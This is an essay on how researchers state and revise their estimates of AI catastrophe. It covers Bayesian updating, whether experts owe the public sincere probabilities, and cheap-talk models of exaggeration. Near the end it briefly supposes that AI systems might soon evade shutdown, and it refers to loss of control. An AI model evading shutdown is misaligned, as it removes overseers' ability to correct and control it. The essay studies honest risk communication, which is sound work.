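Public debate relies more on well-known people's estimates than on survey medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a typical list of these estimates, drawn partly from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The undated estimates range from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. The list has Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, not the chance of extinction.

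The table below lists the outcome and deadline for each number where the quotation includes them. The statements by Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Neel Nanda is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

| Who and when | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
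|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None quoted |
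| Amodei, by 2025 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None quoted |
| Hendrycks, by 2025 | Over 80% | "Doom" | None quoted |
| LeCun, by 2025 | Under 0.01% | "Doom" | None quoted |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Nanda, September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None quoted |

Some of these estimates can be compared. Bengio and Amodei describe roughly the same outcome and broadly agree. Hubinger and Nanda both mean extinction, but Hubinger's claim is stronger because it has a deadline. Measuring change would require two numbers from the same person for the same outcome at different times, and none of the rows has that.

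Christiano comes closest. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he "now" sees the near-term risk quoted in the table, which suggests that he has become more worried. But his 2023 estimates covered a period starting when someone builds powerful AI, while the 2026 statement covers a period starting when it was made. Suppose someone always gives a 40% chance of disaster if powerful AI arrives. If she raises her estimate of the chance that it arrives within three years from 5% to 50%, her estimate of the chance of a disaster from AI that arrives in that period rises from 2% to 20%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous the technology is.

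Hendrycks has also spoken again, calling for a pause in training frontier AI, according to Constantin's November 2026 report, *DealBook AGI panel*. Someone could support a pause with a risk estimate of 80% or 5%, so the call does not show whether his estimate has changed, or in which direction.

### When a rising estimate is a warning sign

If a researcher says 10% today but is sure she will say 20% next year, she must believe that the evidence already points to 20% or soon will, so she ought to say 20% now. More generally, a coherent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each.

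For example, a researcher might think there is a one in four chance of bad news that would raise her risk estimate to 25%, and a three in four chance of reassuring news that would lower it to 5%. The average is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%, so her estimate for now should be 10%. If the bad news comes, she can move to 25% without having made an error. A change would suggest an error if she, or anyone who knew her past estimates, could have predicted whether her estimate would rise or fall on average.

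This also limits how often estimates should rise sharply. A coherent person who starts at 5% has at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 20%, because if she got there more often, her average later estimate would exceed 5%. One person who quadruples her estimate may have had bad news. If most people in a field quadruple theirs, either they have all reacted to the same surprising news or their first estimates were too low.

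The rule applies only when the event stays the same. "Within the next decade" covers a different ten years each time someone says it, so an estimate phrased that way can rise each year as powerful AI gets closer. An estimate of the chance of disaster by 2100 should usually fall slightly with each year that passes without one.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test in 2021 that also catches people who swing back and forth without a trend. It compares two quantities:

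- **Movement.** Square each change in the estimate and add up the squares.
- **Fall in uncertainty.** Measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and subtract the final value from the first.

For a coherent person, movement equals the fall in uncertainty, on average. In the example above, expected movement is 0.25 × 0.15² + 0.75 × 0.05² = 0.0075. Uncertainty starts at 0.09, and its expected value after the news is 0.25 × 0.1875 + 0.75 × 0.0475 = 0.0825, a fall of 0.0075.

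Suppose someone says 10%, 30%, 10%, 30% and 10% in five successive years. Her movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but her uncertainty has not fallen, so she has probably been overreacting to each year's news. If her estimate instead falls from 10% to 0% in ten equal steps, her movement is only 0.001 while her uncertainty falls by 0.09, which suggests that she reacts too slowly.

One person's record proves little, because the two quantities match only on average. For example, when bad news raises a coherent researcher's estimate from 10% to 25%, her uncertainty rises too. The test needs many people or many questions, and the questions must not all depend on the same news. Estimates of AI catastrophe are poorly suited to this test because one new model can change everyone's estimate at once.

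The surveys' median estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome went 5%, 2%, 5%, 5%, each from a different set of people, so they do not show the steady climb that would be most suspicious. Forecasts of AI progress have moved in both directions. Of 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, researchers in the later surveys expected 15 to take longer. Then, between 2022 and 2023, they brought forward 21 of 32. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Forecasters who keep finding that AI has advanced faster than they predicted should allow for that in their next forecast.

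### Why the public numbers seem higher

Someone who follows the news could reasonably think that researchers' estimates have risen sharply, and new evidence accounts for some of this apparent rise. The panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, so signs of rapid progress should raise their estimates. Leaving out the middle scenario for simplicity, an expert who raises the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 8%. That is a large change, but much smaller than a rise from 5% to 25%.

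Differences of that size come mostly from surveying different groups. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. People at the 2026 summit gave 25%, though for a broader outcome. No group surveyed twice has changed its estimate by nearly that much. When a reporter switches from quoting conference authors to quoting safety researchers, readers see higher estimates even if nobody has changed their mind.

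Researchers have also become more willing to express concern in public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request that the US government help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement doesn't include a probability estimate.

Public estimates can rise without anyone changing their mind if people who used to keep quiet or understate their estimates start sharing them openly. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wondered whether people who attach their names to estimates tend to have lower ones. The commenter also thought that knowing the organiser's views might have influenced respondents. If people willing to be named do tend to have lower estimates, public estimates should rise as speaking out becomes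 safer.

The 2023 survey offers some support for this explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda called a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high" in September 2026. Three years earlier, 47% of researchers who answered the plain extinction question had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Nanda's estimate was news mainly because a DeepMind researcher stated it publicly. Hubinger's estimate is harder to explain this way, because the survey question had no ten-year deadline and included outcomes that people would survive. New evidence about the speed of AI progress probably does more to explain claims about the near term.

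## Do researchers owe the public the probability they actually hold?

Ben, the hypothetical researcher who believes the risk is 40% but tells a committee it is 10%, might argue that the committee will at least act on 10%. Whether that excuses him depends on what listeners are entitled to expect from an expert.

### The case for sincerity

Someone who hears a researcher put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% usually can't check the number. She would need years to learn the field, and even then no outcome would show her whether the number was right. She has to rely on the researcher both being competent and saying what he thinks, because his competence doesn't help her if the number he states isn't the one he believes.

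How people act on a risk estimate also depends on their values. Imagine a legislature that would impose a long pause in AI development if the risk of catastrophe were at least 15%. That threshold reflects how its members weigh the lives a pause might save against the medicines and income it would delay. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% but says 20% gets the pause. He could have got it honestly by persuading the members to lower their threshold to 10%, but then they would have known what they were deciding and could have refused. Doubling every estimate has the same effect on the vote as secretly halving the threshold to 7.5%. The researcher has replaced the legislature's judgement of what safety is worth with his own, and in a democracy that judgement belongs to citizens and the people they elect. A researcher who halves his estimate takes the decision from them in the same way.

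A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, applies this strictly: the public should be able to rely on scientists for the true state of the science, whatever its political import. (The post uses a shortened quotation to accuse Schneider of recommending the opposite, but the principle doesn't depend on him.)

A sincere estimate can still leave listeners poorly informed. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) discusses the 2007 projection by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and West Antarctica, because scientists did not know enough to quantify it. The panel disclosed the omission, but a reader who remembered only the range could easily underestimate the danger.

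Keohane and colleagues propose five principles for such cases: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They think some of these matter in themselves, while scientists may trade others off against each other. The sea-level range gave up relevance for precision, since people who plan coastal defences particularly need to know about the bad cases. An AI researcher could do the same by giving 2% for AI-assisted pandemics, which she can partly model, and leaving out loss of control because she can't model it. She would be sincere about the 2%, but many listeners would take it as her estimate of the total risk from AI.

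### Attacks on understatement

Some of the angriest complaints from inside the AI field are that researchers understate the risks, whereas outsiders mostly accuse them of exaggerating. In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately thought that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards artificial general intelligence, and that continuing meant more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. In public, the same people endorsed milder measures such as responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe call this lying because, in their view, it hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, whatever the motive. They also say it hurts those who do speak up by making them look like a fringe.

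Several readers thought that the essay confused a person's beliefs with the policy they campaign for. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay compares someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. That is honest as long as she doesn't deny preferring $20. Another commenter, replying to Leahy and Gabe on the Alignment Forum, gave some rough estimates of the probability of doom:

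| Assumption | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in scaling up AI in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator enforces safety standards from 2024 | 5% |
| Countries jointly halt all AI progress, including hardware, for ten years or more | 3% |

A person with these beliefs has good reason to campaign for a regulator instead of an American pause, and hides nothing by doing so. Paul Christiano, whom the essay accuses of the "loudest silence", replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. So a modest proposal is weak evidence that its author is hiding a high estimate.

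Researchers also can't be expected to say everything they believe. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think* points out that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* offers a more workable rule, which depends on whether anyone has asked. Policy advocates who worry more about an AI takeover can talk about AI-designed bioweapons without lying, as long as they believe in both dangers. But if someone asked them directly about a takeover, it would be a lie to imply a lower risk than they believe.

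A US Senate hearing in 2023 shows how hard this rule is to apply. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The scientist Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, told the committee that Altman had never named his worst fear. When asked again, Altman said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world". One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calls that a lie of omission.

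At the other hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, how much risk artificial general intelligence poses and how likely it is to matter soon. Matheny said "I don't know" and went on to list useful regulations. One commenter thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed, while another thought that calling "I don't know" a lie went too far. Matheny may have been telling the truth. But a witness who is unsure and has a rough estimate can state both the uncertainty and the estimate, for instance by saying "nobody knows, and my own guess is about one in five".

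In the published conversation *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had once shared Conjecture's anger describes becoming more sympathetic to policy staff after moving to Washington. She still thinks people who hide their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but considers "lying" and "cowardice" the wrong words.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more practical case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start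 in as little as three years.

Soares also cites the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is strong support for such a blunt book, though Soares adds that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some anecdotes point the other way. A commenter who had interviewed policy staff for a grant evaluation had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost credibility by admitting they feared an AI takeover.

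Soares judges speakers' courage by whether they have named the main problem and said how bad they think it is, so people with moderate beliefs can pass his test. But he also advises people to talk about the danger as if it were obvious, and a commenter objects that this annoys listeners who don't find it obvious. It could also mislead them, because a researcher who puts the risk at 30% but talks as if no sensible person could disagree conveys a much higher number. Soares replies that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't.

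### The case for shading

Few researchers defend shading openly, but the argument for raising an estimate is easy to reconstruct:

1. The stakes are extreme, because the danger is permanent and affects everyone.
2. Audiences react too weakly to honest estimates.
3. A shaded estimate would move them towards the right reaction.
4. The good this does outweighs the trust it costs.

Premises 2 and 3 are mainly empirical. Premises 1 and 4 combine empirical claims with judgements about what matters.

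High stakes do not favour overstating a risk over understating it, even though most people on every side would accept that extinction is an extreme outcome. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could argue that each year of delay leads to millions of deaths, and so tell the legislature that the risk of extinction is 0.01% while believing it is 1%. If the stakes excuse a campaigner who exaggerates the risk, they also excuse this person, and the legislature learns little about the risk from either number.

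The second premise has some support. A commenter on Soares's essay says that people constantly hear warnings about small chances of enormous disasters and have learned to ignore them. But whether a reaction is too weak depends partly on the listener's values. A voter who hears 10% and still opposes a pause may have failed to grasp the number, or may have grasped it and care more about what would be lost in a pause. Only failing to grasp the number is a mistake, and the researcher can correct it without giving a false number, for instance by saying that 10% is a little less likely than getting heads on three coin tosses in a row.

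The third premise requires researchers to predict how an audience will react, and they disagree even about whether to raise or lower their estimates. Ben lowers his because he thinks the committee would dismiss him if he gave a high one, while a colleague might raise hers because she thinks the same committee would ignore a low one.

Experience doesn't easily settle such disagreements. SB 1047, a California bill, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill was too mild to be believed, since people who truly expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the outcome fits both views.

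Shading can also mislead other researchers. Suppose everyone in a field would estimate the risk at 10% before considering what others think. Each of them then forms a belief by averaging that 10% equally with what their colleagues say in public, and publicly states one and a half times that belief. If nobody knows that the others are shading, they will eventually all believe 20% and say 30%, although none of them has learned anything new about AI.

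Experiments could help settle whether the gain outweighs the lost trust, but individual researchers are badly placed to judge it. Desmond, writing about experts in the Covid pandemic, describes the temptation to play down uncertainty because doing so can spur people to act, though the expert may turn out to be wrong. A researcher who shades an estimate may think there is only a 5% chance of being found out. If 30 researchers independently take that chance, there is a 79% chance that at least one is exposed, and colleagues who never shaded their estimates will lose credibility too.

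Even if all four premises were true, the researcher would still be deciding for the legislature which reaction is right. He also couldn't explain his reasoning to the legislature, because members who knew he had raised the number would adjust it back down. Someone might still defend a lie in a sudden emergency, when it would clearly save lives and there is no time to explain. Public estimates of AI risk don't fit that exception well, because researchers repeat them to many audiences over years.

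### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have a more respectable argument for letting the harm an error could do affect what scientists say. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

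Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show a 99% probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. Whether a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, her verdict will suit only one of them. If she reports the 99% instead, both can decide for themselves.

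This reply also counts against shading. The audience for an AI risk estimate includes legislators considering a ban, insurers setting prices and students choosing careers. If a researcher raises the number to get the right vote from the legislators, it will mislead the insurers and students.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability is accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, so she must again judge whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that kind of hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He admitted others, including that textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without probabilities.

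The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. In one influential study, scientists gave groups of 50 female rats different doses of dioxin, and the lowest dose caused no detectable rise in cancer. Low doses might be harmless, or they might cause cancer at a rate the study could not detect, because a group of 50 is too small to reveal one extra cancer per hundred rats.

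Countries that assumed that some dose of dioxin was harmless allowed about a hundred times as much of it in the environment as countries that didn't. Douglas argues that scientists who interpret such data should weigh the harm of weak protection against the cost of needless regulation. They can't leave this entirely to policymakers, who never see many of the choices scientists make.

Jeffrey still has defenders. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that the argument models risk assessment poorly, as a series of decisions to accept or reject hypotheses. *Individual values and inductive risk* renews Jeffrey's reply using the theory that beliefs come in degrees.

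Jeffrey's reply is in one respect stronger than usual for p(doom), because a researcher who states a subjective probability can report her belief without accepting that the number is correct. Douglas's argument still applies to the work that produced the belief, such as deciding which past cases to compare AI with or when to stop looking for further dangers.

Suppose a researcher gets a risk estimate of 4% from the history of earlier technologies and 16% from an analysis of how people might lose control of AI. She finds them equally credible, so she believes 10%. Because overlooking a danger would be so harmful, she can reasonably take another month to check whether the 4% leaves something out. She can also publish before she feels certain, and tell people about the 16% as well as the 10%. But she can't give 16% as her own estimate on the grounds that the world would be safer if people believed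 it. Douglas accepts this limit too, agreeing with Hempel that wanting something to be true is never a reason to conclude that it is. A cautious legislator who knows all three numbers can choose to plan for 16%.

### Can sincerity mislead the public?

The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John rejects the duty of sincerity for a different reason. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that believing otherwise is politically dangerous. He reasons that the public mostly learns from science as an institution, so whether a claim has met the institution's standards matters more than whether a particular scientist privately believes it.

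John adds that openness can mislead people because many of them have a false "folk philosophy of science", an idealised picture of how scientists work. Moore (2018), replying to John, discusses John's main example, the "Climategate" affair of 2009, in which someone released thousands of private emails from climate scientists. Ordinary bickering and decisions about presentation looked like fraud to people with this idealised picture, and the scientists lost trust that they still deserved.

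An AI researcher could have the same problem if she admits that her 10% estimate is a judgement and that she might have said 5% or 20% on another day. Listeners who think scientists only report measurements may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Moore considers John's position paternalistic and compares it to a 1961 survey in which about 90% of American doctors said they would usually not tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared suicides, without good evidence. Moore thinks experts' distrust of the public matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view as paternalistic. *Lying increases trust in science* agrees with John that disclosing bad news can lower trust, but proposes to fix this by teaching people that science is fallible. Impact Ethics' *Trust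 Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that secrecy also erodes trust when people suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good.

John's argument does little to justify shading an estimate of AI risk, even if he is right about climate science. Hundreds of scientists review an IPCC report, so readers can rely on it without knowing what each author privately thinks. No institution checks a researcher's p(doom) in this way. A p(doom) is useful mainly as a report of what an informed person believes, so it has little use if the researcher doesn't believe it.

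John would also replace the duty of sincerity with a rule against "wishful speaking", in which scientists say something because of the good that would come of people believing it. As in wishful thinking, wishes take the place of evidence. Ben breaks this rule when he tells the committee 10%.

### Changing roles

Some researchers want to do more than report their results. *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* discusses the view of Sherwood Rowland, a chemist who helped discover the threat to the ozone layer, that scientists should make sure people understand and use their findings. The climate scientist Simon Donner suggests thinking of science and advocacy as opposite ends of a continuum. He wants scientists to choose their place on it deliberately, using critical self-analysis and research on communication.

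In AI, a researcher near the scientific end might publish a survey of other people's estimates. Further along, she might give her own estimate, then call the risk unacceptable, and finally campaign for a particular bill. She can do several of these things in one interview if she tells the audience when she switches from one to the next. For example, she might say that her professional judgement puts the risk at 10%, and then that, speaking as a citizen, she finds 10% intolerable and supports a pause.

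Once a researcher has announced that she is speaking as a campaigner rather than a scientist, she can argue for one side, choose her emphasis and back a compromise she thinks could pass. But she should give the same probability in both roles, because she has the same evidence. If she says 10% as a scientist and 30% as a campaigner, at least one of the numbers is not what she believes. Courts similarly let lawyers argue for one side but forbid them to invent evidence.

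A short clip of the interview can also easily leave out the words "speaking as a citizen" but keep her number and job title. Viewers will then take the number as her expert opinion.

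## Does exaggeration still work once the audience expects it?

Listeners who expect researchers to exaggerate will discount what they hear. Suppose half of all AI researchers believe the risk of catastrophe is 5% and the other half believe it is 40%, and that a listener would adopt whatever probability a researcher really holds. If every researcher says 40%, a listener who knows this learns nothing from the number and falls back on the average belief, 22.5%. So even researchers who sincerely believe 40% have their estimate cut almost in half.

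The audience should discount a high estimate less if fewer researchers exaggerate. Suppose 40 researchers believe the risk is 40%, another 40 believe it is 5%, and a quarter of the second group say 40%. Then 50 researchers say 40%, but 10 of them believe 5%, so the average belief among those who say 40% is (40 × 40% + 10 × 5%) / 50 = 33%.

Averaged over all 80 researchers, the listener's belief is 22.5% in both cases, the same as if everyone were honest. So inflation can't make a listener who knows how common it is more worried on average. Instead, it makes her too worried after hearing from someone who believes 5%, and not worried enough after hearing from someone who believes 40%. She can also go wrong by overestimating how common inflation is. If she thinks everyone in the 5% group inflates when only a quarter do, she ends up believing 22.5% after a statement that should leave her at 33%.

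### How much a biased speaker can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much information the speaker can still convey when both sides think this way. Their setting is called "cheap talk", because the speaker can send any message without penalty and the listener can't check it. In the simplest version, the speaker knows a true value between 0 and 1, while the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The listener hears a message and chooses an action, also a number between 0 and 1. She wants the action to equal the true value, while the speaker wants it to be higher than that by a fixed amount, the bias, which both of them know. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they wanted.

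For AI, the true value could be the probability of catastrophe, and the action could be the strength of society's response. A speaker with a bias of 0.1 who knows that the probability is 30% wants the response that would suit a probability of 40%.

Exact numbers don't work here. If the listener took them at face value, a speaker who knew 0.3 would say 0.4. If the listener then subtracted 0.1, the speaker would say 0.5, and so on. Only coarse messages are credible, and a lecture by the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, gives the rule for where one message stops and the next begins:

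next cut-off = 2 × this cut-off − previous cut-off + 4 × bias

With two messages there is a single cut-off c between the ends of the scale, 0 and 1, so 1 = 2c − 0 + 0.4, and c = 0.3. The speaker can say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener responds with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who knows the value is 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. She tells the truth because the only exaggeration available would get her 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

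A third message is possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 the single cut-off falls to zero, and at that bias or any higher one, no message carries any information.

The speaker loses from this as well. With a bias of 0.1, the listener's average loss is 0.083 if the listener learns nothing, 0.031 with the two messages, and zero if the speaker always reports the exact value. The speaker's average loss is 0.01 higher in each case, so she too would do best if she could commit in advance to reporting honestly. But the listener knows that the speaker will be tempted to exaggerate once she learns the value.

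### Where the model fits AI risk badly

No AI researcher knows the true probability of catastrophe, so a listener who hears 40% has to allow for honest error as well as bias. The model includes only bias. It also assumes that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which makes it easier for the speaker to inform the listener. If the listener is already sure that the risk is between 0 and 20%, the range is a fifth as wide, so a bias of 0.1 does as much harm as a bias of 0.5 would on the full scale, and the listener learns nothing from the estimate.

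Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Researchers speak in public many times, colleagues may notice if their numbers vary, and most people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from lying with no downside to lying being impossible, and researchers are somewhere in between.

The biggest problem is that the public may not know a speaker's bias. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study investors who can't tell whether a stock analyst is honest or wants to push the price up. Any such doubt prevents the analyst from conveying everything she knows. Under certain conditions an honest analyst can credibly give bad news about a company, but she can never credibly give good news, because a dishonest one would say the same. For AI the directions are reversed, so people who suspect that a researcher is campaigning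 can believe her when she says the risk is low, but not fully when she says it is high. Other people's exaggeration therefore mostly hurts researchers whose honest estimates are high.

Some listeners take every message literally, and *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) includes them in its model. If the scale has no upper limit, the speaker inflates her estimate by her bias, which is how far above her own estimate she wants listeners' estimates to be, divided by the share of naive listeners. With a bias of 10 percentage points and half the audience naive, she adds 10 / 0.5 = 20 points, so if she believes 10% she says 30%. Sophisticated listeners subtract the 20 points and recover the 10%. Naive listeners act on 30%, which is more than the 20% she wanted, and this keeps her from exaggerating further.

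If only a quarter of listeners are naive, the same speaker says 50%. Warning the public about exaggeration can therefore increase it. Probabilities have an upper limit, however, so speakers who believe the risk is high have less room to exaggerate. With this limit, sophisticated listeners can still infer exactly what a speaker believes from a low estimate, but only roughly from a high one. The range they can decode exactly shrinks as fewer listeners are naive.

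Stock markets offer some evidence on how many people discount exaggeration. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, compared analysts' recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Only 4.5% of recommendations were negative. Large investors allowed for this, showing no unusual reaction to "buy" and selling when analysts said "hold". Small investors took the advice literally, and were just as keen on a stock when the analyst's bank was helping the company issue shares.

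Most people hear about AI risk only occasionally and get no feedback, so they are probably more like the small investors. An exaggerated estimate might then persuade voters while their legislators' advisers ignore it.

### Can exaggeration help people cooperate?

The models so far treat accurate belief as the best outcome for the listener. That may be wrong when everyone would do too little even with accurate beliefs. Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements*, model countries deciding whether to join a climate agreement. Each country benefits from the others' emission cuts whether or not it joins, so too few join. Unlike the countries, a media organisation knows whether climate damage will be modest or huge, and it may make modest damage sound huge.

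If the damage is modest, exaggeration helps. It makes countries too pessimistic, so more of them join, and their excessive worry offsets the temptation to free-ride. If the damage is huge, countries know they might have heard the same report had it been modest, so they don't trust it enough and even fewer join. Before anyone knows which case is real, the overall effect could be good or bad.

Suppose exaggeration produces a benefit of 10 when damage is modest and a loss of 20 when damage is huge. Exaggeration is then worthwhile on average only if modest damage is more than twice as likely as huge damage.

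The free-riding problem also applies to AI, because each company or country would like the others to slow down first. But the tradeoff looks worse for AI, because people who exaggerate its risk usually do so out of fear of the severe case, which is the case where lost credibility does the harm. The model also assumes that wider participation is good for the world, and many people dispute that this is true of restrictions on AI.

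The article caused a row as soon as it appeared online in April 2014. The climate sceptic Anthony Watts wrote on his blog that it openly advocated false claims about global warming, and *Townhall* magazine ran the headline "Academics 'Prove' It's Okay To Lie About Climate Change". Sou (2014), in *Ignoble cause*, a post on the blog HotWhopper, pointed out that the abstract concerns news media and campaign groups, not climate scientists, and recommends nothing. One of Watts's readers made a similar point and quoted the passage about lost trust. Hong and Zhao replied in *Media bias and the climate issue* (2014) that explaining why media have an incentive to exaggerate doesn't justify lying. They guessed that most of the outlets attacking the paper had not read it.

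The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk was a better-informed critic. In *Information manipulation a good idea?*, Lusk quotes the article's description of information manipulation as a "novel mechanism" alongside taxes and quotas, which does sound like a recommendation. Lusk asks how anyone could know that an exaggeration will produce the right amount of action, and what happens when people find out. Hong and Zhao replied in an email, which Lusk published in *Information manipulation revisited*. They said that their model already includes the loss of credibility and leaves the overall effect ambiguous.

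That answers only part of the objection, because countries in the model know from the start that the media may exaggerate, so discovering an exaggeration doesn't shock them. Real people who trust a number and then learn that the speaker made it up may get angry and discount her later statements far more than the model predicts.

### What makes a high estimate believable

One remedy is for the speaker to give something up. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that speakers who can visibly sacrifice money may be able to convey more than with words alone. The sacrifice must be one that people who hold the stated belief are much more willing to make than people who don't.

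In the earlier example, half the researchers believe the risk is 5%, half believe it is 40%, and all of them say 40%. Suppose one in five of those who believe 40% would give up their company shares in order to speak out, but only one in fifty of those who believe 5% would. When someone who has given up shares says 40%, the audience can then infer an average belief of about 37%, instead of 22.5%.

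Resigning can work in the same way, as when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. A resignation shows that a researcher is sincere, but not that her estimate is accurate. Ana, the hypothetical researcher who believes 60% and is badly calibrated, might resign without hesitation. Other motives, such as a better job or a book contract, make a resignation weaker evidence of sincerity. Staying isn't good evidence of a low estimate either, because someone who believes 40% may think she can do more to reduce the risk from inside.

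A researcher can also publish forecasts that others can check within a year or two. If she adds 20 percentage points to her estimate of every danger, her near-term forecasts will be too high as well, and others will be able to see this once enough of them resolve. A calculating speaker could avoid detection by exaggerating only on questions that won't resolve. It helps if the forecasts concern steps toward the catastrophe she describes. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% because she expects AI systems to evade shutdown soon should say how likely that is by a given date. She risks losing some trust if the forecast is wrong, but listeners can at least see whether she then changes her mind.

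Evidence that outsiders can verify is even stronger. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) models a climate panel that can withhold findings but can't fabricate them without getting caught. If countries know that the panel is perfectly informed, it reveals everything, because they would take silence as a sign that it was hiding something. If the panel might be uninformed, it can sometimes withhold findings that would reduce cooperation. Similarly, an AI company's silence about a safety test is informative only if outsiders know that it ran the test.

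A statement against the speaker's interest can be credible even though making it takes no money or effort. In Wolitzky's lecture, a speaker whom everyone knows to be biased upwards can "confess" that the true value is the lowest possible one. A campaigner for an AI pause who says that a particular danger has turned out to be negligible is credible for the same reason. Listeners can apply this test only if they know the speaker's interest, and with company staff they often don't.

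### The conflicting incentives of company staff

Critics suspect people who work at AI companies of both overstating and understating the risk. A system that could end civilisation sounds powerful, so a high estimate might attract investors and customers. It might also encourage expensive safety rules that a large company can afford and its smaller rivals can't. But a high estimate could also bring rules that delay the company's own products, or give a plaintiff something to quote in court.

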